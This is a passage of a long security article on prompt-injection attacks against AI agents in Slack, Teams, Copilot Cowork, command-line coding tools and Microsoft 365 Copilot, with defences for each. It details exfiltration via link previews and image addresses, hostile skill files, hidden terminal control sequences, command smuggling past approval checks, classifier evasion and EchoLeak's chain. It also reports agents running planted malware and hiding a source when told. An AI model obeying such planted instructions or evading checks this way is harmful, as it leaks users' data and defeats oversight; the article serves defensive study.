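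Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, a secondhand summary, reports that the combination most often affected was Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Other affected combinations included Slack with a bot for the coding tool Cursor, and Discord with OpenClaw, an agent people reach through messaging apps. Claude in Slack and OpenClaw in WhatsApp seemed less vulnerable.

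A log entry is good evidence that something fetched the link, and usually of which app did so. The ranking is much weaker evidence. Volunteers chose what to test, and PromptArmor relied on them to report which agent they had used. One reader on Hacker News thought that the results page needed to sanitise its input. The counts also depend on how many people tested each pair of agent and app. If 200 people test one pair and 5 test another, the first can rank higher even if it leaks less often. The results can show that a pair leaks in some configuration, but not how often it leaks or that any pair is safe.

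The test also covered only the last step of an attack, whether a preview would send data out. It did not cover whether a hostile document could get the agent to write the link.

PromptArmor clearly established that OpenClaw in Telegram allowed previews by default. Users could turn them off by adding a line to OpenClaw's configuration file, which stopped the requests to the test site.

### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

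Teams and Outlook messages can also contain images that the app requests from outside servers when someone opens the message. PromptArmor used this in May 2026 to get files out of Microsoft 365 with Copilot Cowork, which was then in preview. Cowork sends email, posts in Teams, schedules meetings and edits documents on the user's behalf. Microsoft released it to all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers on 16 June, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*.

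According to Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, the "primary safety mechanism" is action approval, in which Cowork shows the user a preview and waits for approval before it sends an email or posts a message. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

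The exemption makes sense if the only danger in a message is that the wrong person might read it. Microsoft's card mentions tests of whether an attacker could make Cowork email unintended recipients. Such a test would not catch this attack, because the message goes to the intended recipient.

PromptArmor's attack began with a skill, which in Cowork is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. (Alexa's skills were apps with their own code.) Users can write skills themselves or upload ones they find online, and Cowork loads them from a folder in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The attack then proceeded as follows.

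1. The victim uploads an 81-line skill file in which five lines are hostile.
2. The victim asks Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loads the skill.
3. The hostile lines claim that a service exists to create document previews for the recap. To use it, Cowork fetches a pre-authenticated download link for each file. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.
4. Cowork writes the links into the addresses of images on the attacker's server and posts the result to the victim in Teams.
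5. The victim opens Teams, which requests the images. The attacker reads the download links in the server's log and fetches the files.

The attack needed no approval at any step. Cowork's record of the task listed the Teams action, but even clicking on it did not show the harmful content of the message.

The whole chain worked in all five trials, and the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork loaded the skill. Five trials are too few to give a precise rate, since an attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about 5% of the time. But even a 55% rate would be alarming, because Cowork lets users schedule recurring prompts, and a weekly review is an obvious one to schedule.

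PromptArmor first ran the attack on the automatic setting, which switched between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. It then used only Opus 4.7, the stronger model. The same text still worked, and the attacker got more files because the model searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

In this case the attacker's text arrived as a skill, whereas Slack AI retrieved it as a search result, which the model should have treated as information. A skill is supposed to give instructions, so a model that follows one is behaving as designed. The model has no label showing whether the user wrote the skill or downloaded it. Hostile text can also arrive through web pages, connected tools or email. Email was the route in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025.

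PromptArmor presented the exemption as a design risk rather than a specific bug. It reported a separate flaw in Cowork's isolated environment to Microsoft. Microsoft's FAQ for the general release describes the approval prompt but doesn't mention an exemption for messages users send themselves. Microsoft does warn there that it does not validate custom skills.

Another team later got data out without sending a message. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) reports a conference demonstration by the security firm Altered Security. The attacker tricked a fictional finance chief into granting access to her account, used it to reach her OneDrive, and replaced a skill that summarised newsletters from her private Gmail. The new version still produced the summary but also collected personal data from her mail and saved everything to a file. Cowork put the file in her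 OneDrive, where the attacker retrieved it.

This attack is harder to carry out because it starts with a stolen login and, according to the speaker, building a working skill took a lot of trial and error. Heil notes that the agent detected no violation because it had only written to the user's own storage. The attacker could read what the agent put in the private Slack channel, the message to oneself and the personal folder, though all three looked like places that only insiders could reach.

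### Who can stop each leak

Several parties share control of the path from a planted message to the attacker's server, and most of the measures below are available to only one or two of them.

| Measure | Who has to apply it | Effect on these attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off link previews | Developer of the app that posts | Stops the leak through Anthropic's Slack program. A user can still click. |
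| Remove links and outside images, or allow only approved domains | Developer of the bot or of the chat app | Can stop the Slack AI, preview and Cowork leaks |
| Limit search to trusted channels | Slack, or the developer of the search | Keeps the attacker's message away from Slack AI |
| Narrow the app's permissions | Developer and administrator | Reduces what an attacker can steal |
| Cite every message used | Developer of the assistant | Helps people trace an attack, but doesn't stop it |
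| Ask before every message | Microsoft, for Cowork | Can stop the Cowork leak if the user spots the image addresses |

Previews remain on by default, according to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, so developers have to turn them off wherever their app posts. Rehberger's patch for Anthropic's program, for example, added the two settings for this to the function that posts messages and the one that replies in threads. Readers can also hide previews, as Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains, but this only changes what they see themselves, so it probably doesn't stop Slack's crawler from visiting the link. PromptArmor would like chat apps to offer a preview setting for each channel, so that a company could have agents post only in channels where previews are off. This would be more dependable than relying on every developer to remember two settings.

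Filtering links covers more cases because it also works against clicks and images. Slack's URL filtering is meant to reduce phishing, and a filter that looks for known malicious sites could miss a domain an attacker has just registered. A list of approved domains is stricter, but the leak from Google's Bard showed that such a list fails if an attacker can run code on an approved domain.

A bot could also refuse to display any link that doesn't appear word for word in one of its sources. This rule would have stopped the theft of the API key, since the model composed that link itself, but not the phishing link, which the attacker had written. An attacker could get around the rule by posting a ready-made link for each letter of the alphabet and having the model spell out the secret. OpenAI has safeguards meant to stop its agents from leaking data through the addresses they fetch, but it cautions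 that the safeguards don't make the fetched pages trustworthy.

Slack faces a harder choice with search. It could leave out public channels that the user hasn't joined, or channels with a single member, either of which would have kept the attacker's message from the model. But people use such a search largely to find what colleagues wrote elsewhere in the company. A milder rule could allow facts from those messages but block links. Permission inheritance, which Slack emphasises in its current guidance, would not have stopped the 2024 attack, because Marek was allowed to read the attacker's message.

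Slack also describes filters that check users' queries for prompt injection in Slackbot and AI search. In an indirect attack, the user's query is harmless. Marek only asked for his own key, and the malicious text was in a message that the search retrieved. Any protection against that message has to come from Slack's other guardrails.

Developers can provide complete citations, because ordinary code chooses which messages to put in the context before the model runs. That code can list every message it chose, whatever the model writes. The list might be long, and most users would not read it, but it would let an investigator find the attacker's channel.

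Kemple suggests that companies sort Slack's permission scopes by risk. In Kemple's example, any app may post messages, an app needs approval to read channel history, and only the most trusted internal apps get administrative powers. Administrators can require approval for every new app and automatically approve those that ask only for low-risk scopes. Kemple's ordering underrates the risk of posting, because an agent that gets private data from somewhere else, such as files on a developer's computer, can send it out through a preview with only permission to post.

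In Microsoft 365, administrators can restrict who may open a sensitive site or keep its contents out of Copilot's search. They can also block downloads, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links that PromptArmor stole. This has a major drawback, because people can then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. PromptArmor's guide also recommends that an administrator review each custom skill before anyone uses it. On 30 June 2026, Microsoft published its own security guidance for agents that take actions, but Collab365's *Microsoft issues security rules for AI agents* notes that the available controls still depend on a company's configuration and licences.

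Only Microsoft can remove the exemption for messages to oneself, but companies can follow PromptArmor's advice and tell employees not to use the "Don't ask again" option, which turns off the approval prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends. Microsoft also offers an "Approve All" button for when several requests are waiting.

More prompts would help only if they showed the dangerous part of the message. In the Cowork attack, the danger was in the image addresses, which a normal message preview doesn't display. Cowork has a "Show parameters" option that shows an action's technical details, but few people are likely to open it for a note to themselves. If the approval window loaded the images to preview the message, the download links would leak before the user decided whether to approve it.

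## Command-line agents, from 2024

Command-line agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, work in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. They read and edit files and run programs, normally with all the rights of the person who started them, so an attacker who takes control of one can often copy that person's passwords or install software. Unlike Copilot Cowork, which skipped its approval prompt for some messages, terminal agents usually showed a prompt before a risky step. But researchers found ways to falsify the prompt, to hide what an approved command did, and to make one keypress approve far more than the user realised.

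### What the agent reads on its own

Suppose Marek downloads a small open-source library, starts an agent in its folder and types "what does this do?" The agent's context soon holds much more than his question.

Most tools first load an instruction file from the folder, such as CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md or AGENTS.md, in which developers explain the project to the agent. They also read configuration files, which can grant permissions or name extra programs to start. To answer the question, the agent will probably open the README, the introductory page of most software projects, and some of the code. If it runs a command, it reads the output. It also reads descriptions of the tools that MCP servers offer, and these can contain instructions too. A sample description in *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, an article by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes the false claim that compliance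 rules require the agent to call the tool before doing anything else.

Identifying the speaker is easy here because Marek has logged in to his own computer. These tools mostly did not label the sources of the text in their context, even though strangers wrote nearly all of it.

### A display that obeys its text

A terminal prints most of the characters it receives and interprets the rest, called control sequences, as commands. Most control sequences start with the escape character, followed by a code that changes the colour of the text, moves the cursor or clears the screen. Programs use them for things like progress bars. Text and commands arrive in the same stream, so terminals have for decades had much the same weakness as language models.

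A harmless example needs only a carriage return, a single character that moves the cursor back to the start of the line. Suppose a file contains this character between two sentences:

```
In the file:    Lunch is at 12:00.<carriage return>Lunch is at 13:00.
On the screen:  Lunch is at 13:00.
Made visible:   Lunch is at 12:00.^MLunch is at 13:00.
```

The terminal prints the first sentence, then the second over it, so Marek sees only one lunch time, but a model that reads the file gets both. An attacker would put an instruction for the model in the first sentence and something reassuring in the second.

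Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* explored these effects in December 2024, a week after the researcher Leon Derczynski described how models can write control sequences themselves. Rehberger built a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the summary. Instructions in a hostile page made the program beep, change the colours and clear the screen. Other tests placed text on the user's clipboard. A line break at the end of that text would have run it as a command as soon as the user pasted it, but most terminals, though not all, removed the line break.

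Data could also leave through the terminal. The terminal in the code editor VS Code displayed a clickable link containing private text from the context, though the user had to confirm before it opened. Apple's Terminal had a more serious flaw, which another researcher had described in 2023. A control sequence could make it look up a domain name, and if the model put a secret in that name, the lookup sent the secret to the attacker's server without a click. Rehberger sometimes needed several attempts to get the model to write the right characters. Having the model copy characters already in its context, or run code that printed them, was more reliable. These tests used a demonstration program, so they didn't show that any product in use was vulnerable.

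Trail of Bits reported in April 2025 that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter control sequences from tool descriptions or tool output. In the researchers' test, a tool returned an ordinary description of the user's computers, with one sentence in white text that was invisible on a white background. The sentence named a server for downloading Python packages. Claude Code then recommended that server, which in a real attack could have supplied malicious software. Trail of Bits also used methods that don't depend on the background color. It moved the cursor to cover an instruction with a fake report that a scan had found no vulnerabilities, and cleared the screen to hide longer passages.

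In March 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw caused the same problem in the approval prompt. Its command-line client copied each tool's title into the prompt without removing all control sequences. An attacker could use these sequences to overwrite the prompt, so that the user saw a harmless command while approving a dangerous one (CVE Reports, *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7*, 2026). According to GCVE's vulnerability database entry, *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7* (2026), the sequences also reached the permission logs, which could mislead later investigators. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24, and version 2026.3.25 fixed it by cleaning the titles.

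The flaw's severity score was only 5.3 out of 10, perhaps because an attacker must first expose the user to a malicious tool. A month earlier, GitLab's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026) had described a related flaw in the same client, which automatically approved some tool calls if the tool's name and metadata made them look like read requests. In both cases, the client relied on an untrusted description of a tool, either when asking for permission or when determining whether to ask.

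All of these display attacks are easy to fix. A program can print control characters in a visible form, such as ^M for a carriage return and ^[ for escape, so that the terminal doesn't act on them. Embrace The Red recommends this as the default for anything a model writes. Trail of Bits suggests a simpler filter that replaces only the escape character. That stops the sequences in its own tests, but not the lunch example or Rehberger's trick of deleting text with backspaces, because those characters work without an escape. Making the characters visible only gives the user a chance to notice the hidden instruction, and the model still reads it.

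### How Gemini CLI ran a command nobody saw

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later the security firm Tracebit reported a four-step attack in which a user who asked the tool about a downloaded project could end up running an attacker's commands.

1. The attacker publishes a project with an ordinary Python script and a README that contains the full text of a well-known software licence, with instructions hidden inside it. An experienced developer recognises the licence after a few words and stops reading. The model reads to the end.
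2. The user asks about the project. Following the hidden text, the model asks to run `grep`, a common search command, to find the setup instructions. The user can approve `grep` once or for the rest of the session. Many would choose the second option, since a search often takes several attempts.
3. The model then requests a longer command that starts with `grep` and continues with something else. Gemini CLI treats the whole line as `grep` and runs it without asking. In Tracebit's demonstration, the second part sent the user's environment variables, where developers often keep secret keys, to another server.
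4. Gemini CLI displays the commands that it runs, but the attacker has put a long run of spaces before the harmful part. Everything after the spaces stays off the screen.

The third step works because a shell accepts several commands on one line. For example, `grep Setup README.md; date` searches a file and then prints the date. A check that looks only at the first word finds `grep`, which the user has approved, and misses `date`.

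Tracebit found the attack reliable but did not publish a success rate. Google first rated the report low severity, raised the rating on 23 July, and released a fix two days later in version 0.1.14. The new version showed the whole command and asked about each additional program in it. Google also told Tracebit that the tool's security model centred on sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach, and that anyone who worked without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. But the sandbox was off by default at the time, and a permanent warning gives users no reason to distrust any particular command.

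Codex and Claude Code did not appear vulnerable to Tracebit's attack, partly because they parsed commands more thoroughly. Parsing means splitting the line into its separate commands, as the shell will, and checking each one. This is much better than matching the first word, but shells have complicated rules, and an attacker could exploit any difference between how the checker and the shell read a line. Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists 26 ways to get commands past the checks of 16 coding tools, including four for Claude Code and one for Codex. A safer design also accounts for commands that the checker can't fully analyse. When a user reviews commands by hand, Claude Code now asks before running any such command, even if the user has already approved part of it, according to Anthropic's security documentation.

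### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

Better command checks don't help if the project can start a program without going through the model. An MCP server is often a program on the user's computer, and a project can include a `.mcp.json` file with the command that starts it. Coding agents therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before loading its configuration.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, found that in all four command-line agents it examined, a downloaded project could define an MCP server and approve it on the user's behalf. The server started as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog, and all four dialogs selected the trusting answer by default, so pressing Enter was enough. The server ran with the user's full rights and without a sandbox. The attack didn't need prompt injection, because the server ran before the model had done anything.

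| Tool | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, the dialog only asked whether the user had created or trusted the project and mentioned that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". However, an MCP server can read any file on the computer that the user can.

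Anthropic declined the report. It regards the trust dialog as the security boundary and holds that a user who accepts it has consented to the project's whole configuration. In October 2025 it had fixed a flaw that let servers start before the dialog appeared, because that did cross the boundary. Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to set the boundary there but argues that users can't consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. It considered the behaviour of the other three tools a shared convention and saw no point in reporting it to each vendor as a bug.

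Anthropic's position makes sense for a developer who is about to build and run the project anyway, since the project's own code could do the same damage. It is much weaker for someone like Marek, who only wants to know what a library does and may still be deciding whether to trust it. Claude Code's warnings were also inconsistent. Users got a red warning, with refusal as the default, if a project tried to switch off permission prompts for the built-in tools, but they got no second warning if it started an arbitrary program.

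Later that month, Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) reached the same result with a project whose configuration files were empty. The instruction file tells the agent to copy a video into the documentation folder. The video is a disguised settings file, and its destination is a symbolic link that redirects the copy to the agent's own configuration file. The copy looks harmless in the approval prompt. After the user approves it and restarts the agent, the attacker's server runs. The attack worked on six tools, the four from *TrustFall* plus Codex and xAI's Grok Build.

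OpenAI and Google declined the report because the user had approved the copy. Cursor treated it as a duplicate of an earlier one, and xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa AI published. Anthropic also rejected it, but soon changed Claude Code to warn about some of these writes. Parsing can't prevent this attack, because the command is a file copy. The tool has to determine where the copy will end up before requesting approval. Claude Code's current documentation describes such a check.

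By November 2026 Claude Code also trusted project files less in other ways. A project's settings can't turn permission checks off, according to Anthropic's page on permission modes, though they can still let the agent edit the project's files without asking. MCP servers in a project have their own approval prompt. Claude Code ignores a project's approval of its own servers until the user trusts the folder, according to Anthropic's MCP documentation. The rule covers only untrusted folders, so the *TrustFall* attack may still work once the user accepts the trust dialog. Adversa AI recommends that these tools never accept such approvals from inside a project. This would add little work for teams, since each member could approve a shared server once on their own computer. Developers can already forbid these approvals in a managed settings file, which overrides the project's settings.

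### A security review that ran the malware

A single suggestion in a README can be enough for an attack, even with no hostile configuration. The AI Now Institute showed this in 2026 with Friendly Fire, an attack aimed at people who use coding agents to check other people's software for security problems. The institute tested the attack on Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review mode. In both modes, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action is safe enough to run without asking the user.

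The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, and added a script called `security.sh`. The script appeared to run standard code checks but also launched a malicious program. They placed the source code of a harmless program with a matching name next to the malicious one. They had noticed that Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, so they copied some text from the harmless source into the malicious program to make the two look related. They also added a few lines to the README recommending the script as a security check for contributors.

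The user asked only for security testing of the folder. The agent found the script, judged it safe and ran it without asking. The attack worked in several versions of Claude Code from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

AI Now repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gave no success rate. Both vendors' disclosure policies exclude this kind of attack, but AI Now told the vendors anyway and reported no reply from either.

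Friendly Fire is hard to screen for because its text is ordinary. Many legitimate projects ask contributors to run a checking script, and the user had asked for security testing. In 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, tried something cruder, hiding an instruction for AI agents to delete tests and code, but Claude Code detected it and stopped. A classifier can recognise an instruction to destroy files, but a request to run a script looks the same whether or not the script is safe. A careful human reviewer would run the script only on a computer that holds nothing valuable to an attacker.

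### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

Auto mode exists because people get tired of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many users didn't think the prompts were worth the trouble.

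Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

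Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. That could explain much of the low overall figure, but it explains the decline over a session less well. The testers' task was also easier in one respect, because the dangerous command was in plain view. A tester who refused an obvious attempt to delete files would have had no reason to refuse the file copy in SymJack.

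In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read prompts when there is something worth reading. A prompt is probably most useful when it is rare and describes a whole decision in terms the user understands.

Claude Code removes the contents of files and web pages from what it sends to the classifier, so instructions in a hostile README can't reach the classifier directly. (Information-flow defences take this idea much further.) But Claude Code still sends CLAUDE.md, which an attacker may have written if the project was downloaded. AI Now reports that a version of Friendly Fire that used CLAUDE.md also worked, though AI Now did not establish whether the file had influenced the classifier or only the main model.

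Anthropic also commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode. The Claude results are weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models even with permission checks off. In AI Now's tests, Sonnet 5 did run the planted program. The two teams may have used different versions of Claude Code, but a perfect score on 72 scenarios doesn't show that a new kind of attack would fail.

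Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and by November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law. The mode returns to ordinary prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

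### Sandboxes and network limits

An operating-system sandbox limits what a command can reach, no matter who approved it. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, two tools that make the operating system enforce the limits. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, a command in the sandbox can write only to the project folder unless the user allows more, and can connect only to approved domains. The limits also cover any program the command starts.

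If Marek had used this sandbox, Friendly Fire's program would still have run. By default, it could also have read most of his files, including private keys, because the sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. The network limit would have stopped the program from sending those files to an unknown server, and it would also have stopped the theft in Tracebit's demonstration. The limit on writing matters too, because a program that can write anywhere could interfere with the network limit.

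The sandbox wouldn't stop some of the attacks, though. It covers the commands that the agent runs but not MCP servers, so the program in *TrustFall* would have started outside it. To cover everything, a user has to run the whole agent in a sandbox or container, as Anthropic's comparison of sandbox environments explains. Even that wouldn't stop the leak through Apple's Terminal, because Terminal makes the lookup itself, outside the container. The domain filter checks only the name of the destination, so if a user approves GitHub, a hostile program might be able to publish stolen files there.

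Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on with the `/sandbox` command. The May 2026 version of the guide added that if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The user or an administrator can change this setting. Some common developer tools don't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, which may explain why Anthropic made the classifier the default and left the sandbox optional.

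AI Now doubts that sandboxes are enough, and points to two earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code. Following that advice would rule out most use of coding agents on other people's software, including the security reviews that the attack targeted. Friendly Fire didn't try to escape from a sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out of one. Running the agent in a disposable virtual machine with no passwords on it and a short list of allowed domains would limit what even a successful attacker could steal.

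### Agents in build pipelines

Companies also run these agents in build pipelines, which test and package software automatically whenever someone proposes a change. Anyone can propose a change to a public project. *TrustFall* reports that when Claude Code ran through Anthropic's official GitHub tool, the trust dialog never appeared because nobody was present to answer it. A malicious `.mcp.json` in a proposed change ran immediately and could read any password or signing key that the pipeline held. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs of Claude Code deny by default any action that would need approval. But according to HostTracker, such runs still load a project's MCP servers without asking, and a hostile server does its damage when it starts, before the agent requests any action. Adversa AI advises running agents only on changes that a person has already reviewed, and keeping production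 passwords off the machines that run them.

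## Copilot-style assistants and hostile email, from 2024

Office assistants use an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions, so anyone who knows the employee's email address can send text that the assistant may read. The Slack AI attack required an account in the workspace, and the terminal attacks required somebody to download a project, but an email attack requires neither. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, is the best-studied example. In the most serious attacks on it that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the victim only had to ask it an ordinary work question.

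Suppose Marek asks Copilot how much leave he can carry over. As Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, which gives it access to his mailbox, OneDrive files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. It adds the relevant results to the model's context, alongside his question and the earlier conversation. Like Slack AI, it searches with Marek's permissions, so the results can include salary letters and login codes. Here it might return the staff handbook, a note from HR and a stranger's email headed "Guide to annual leave". The mail system has recorded that the email came from outside the company, but the model receives all three as text.

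### Data in characters that nobody can see

In August 2024 Rehberger published an attack on Copilot that started with an email or a shared document. It contained instructions that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox for other data, such as a Slack login code, and add it to a link. The victim still had to click the link, which looked harmless because Copilot had written the stolen data in invisible characters.

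Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a block of "tag" characters that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. Most software displays nothing for them. The number of each tag character is the ordinary character's number plus 917,504, which is E0000 in the hexadecimal notation that Unicode uses:

```
Letter   Ordinary number   Invisible copy
H        U+0048            U+E0048
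i        U+0069            U+E0069
```

Some language models can read and write these invisible characters, so Copilot could use them to add the login code to the end of the web address. The attacker's server received the whole address, and the attacker could recover the code by subtracting the same number from each invisible character's numeric value. An email that looks like one polite sentence can also contain a paragraph of invisible instructions that only the model reads.

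The remedy for this hidden text is normalisation, in which ordinary code removes the tag characters or replaces them with visible codes. The code runs once before the model reads the text and again before the front end shows the answer. This takes little computation, because a program can check for a range of numbers without understanding the text. Standard Unicode normalisation functions don't provide this protection, because they merge different encodings of the same character, such as the two ways of storing "é", and leave tag characters in place. Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, since the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, and Persian needs an invisible character that controls how letters join.

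Normalisation would have made the stolen data visible but would not have stopped the theft. The attacker could have had Copilot write the code as a random-looking string of ordinary letters and digits, which many legitimate links also contain. Microsoft had fixed the leak by the time Rehberger published. A stronger protection is not to display links to outside sites at all, and Copilot had a filter for this when another team tested it a few months later.

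### EchoLeak, link by link

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, reported to Microsoft that a single email could extract data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. The team called the attack EchoLeak, and the vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-32711. The researchers found a gap in each of Copilot's several protections against such an attack.

The email first had to turn up in a search. Many assistants search by meaning. A model called an embedder turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the search picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to those of the question. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

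$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

where $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for the passage. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. An email about one subject scores well for only a few questions, so the attacker wants one that covers many subjects. Aim Labs sent a long email with sections on employee onboarding, leave of absence and other HR topics, and repeated the same instructions in each. A search system that cuts long texts into chunks would index each section separately. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for answering from retrieved documents.

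Ravia also tried a subtler method on one of OpenAI's embedders. Random spelling changes, which still left the text understandable to a language model, lowered its similarity to the original to as little as 0.7. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" were more similar to each other than that. An attacker could therefore spread copies of one instruction widely across the search space. Aim Labs couldn't use this method against Copilot because Microsoft had not published how its search worked, but the plain headings were enough. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often.

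Next came a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect cross-prompt injection attacks, its name for indirect prompt injection. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the email's human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Such a sentence looks like normal office mail, which is full of requests to collect documents and send them somewhere. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but a classifier that blocked every email asking for information would be useless in an office. (Such classifiers have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them.)

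The attacker's instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the model's context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's filter removed outside links from answers before the user saw them, but it recognised only one of Markdown's two ways to write a link. It caught links with the address directly after the text, but missed those with a short label there and the address for that label further down. The chat page turned both forms into links. Gemini CLI's command check failed similarly because it read a line differently from the shell that ran it. Filtering the page after the software has converted the Markdown avoids this mismatch.

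With these three steps, the attack worked if the user clicked the link. To avoid needing a click, Aim Labs had the model write an image instead, as in the 2023 leaks from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the filter had the same gap for them.

The browser's request for the image then ran into the page's Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends along with a page. The rules list the hosts from which the page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser refuses to load them from anywhere else. A very strict policy for images might look like this:

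```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src https://images.example.com
```

The browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, so it is a deterministic defence. But it only checks the host that the browser contacts. The list for images on Copilot's page, which Ravia published, had 29 distinct entries, and 11 of them covered every subdomain of a domain, including those of SharePoint, Teams and Bing. The attacker needed one allowed host that would fetch another address on request:

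```
Blocked:   browser -> attacker's server
Allowed:   browser -> Microsoft host -> attacker's server
```

Aim Labs found two Microsoft services that an attacker could use to extract data. The first, a SharePoint service, fetched material for embedding in a page. Companies have their own SharePoint subdomains, so the attacker could use one too, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The second, a Teams service that fetched the contents of web addresses, required no invitation. The browser requested an image through Teams, Teams requested the attacker's address, and the secret appeared in the attacker's log. Google's Bard had leaked data in much the same way in 2023, through scripts that strangers could run on Google's own domains.

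The email also instructed its "recipient" never to mention the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot then left it out of the cited sources. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that a victim would have seen at most a broken image. If ordinary code had compiled the list of sources from the search results, the list would still have shown the email.

Anything in the context could leak, including the whole chat history and any file that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to data outside that text, and compares it to an unprivileged program getting a privileged one to open files on its behalf. This describes the failure precisely. Ravia also hopes that a narrower name will lead to narrower defences, as the term "stack overflow" led to stack canaries, values that a program checks to see whether an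 attacker has overwritten its memory. That is less certain, because a canary relies on code comparing two values exactly, and code can't easily determine which sentence in the context made a model look at a particular file.

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as a breakthrough, and it seems to be the first such attack on a major office assistant that needed no particular behaviour from the victim. Willison, in a commentary with the same title as Ravia's post, was less surprised and called it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair, because each step in the attack had a precedent, but combining them let an email from a stranger get through all of Copilot's protections.

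### What Microsoft fixed in 2025

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory rated the flaw critical and required no action from customers, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Nobody reported an attack on a real customer.

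The fix seems to have closed the gap in link handling. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public reports, describe a change that strips images and labelled links from incoming outside mail. They also mention new options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Stripping links makes the attack harder because the email has to supply the attacker's address, though it could spell the address out in words. Reddy and Gujral do not discuss the Teams relay, which Microsoft may also have closed. Changing how links are handled does not affect whether the model follows a stranger's instructions.

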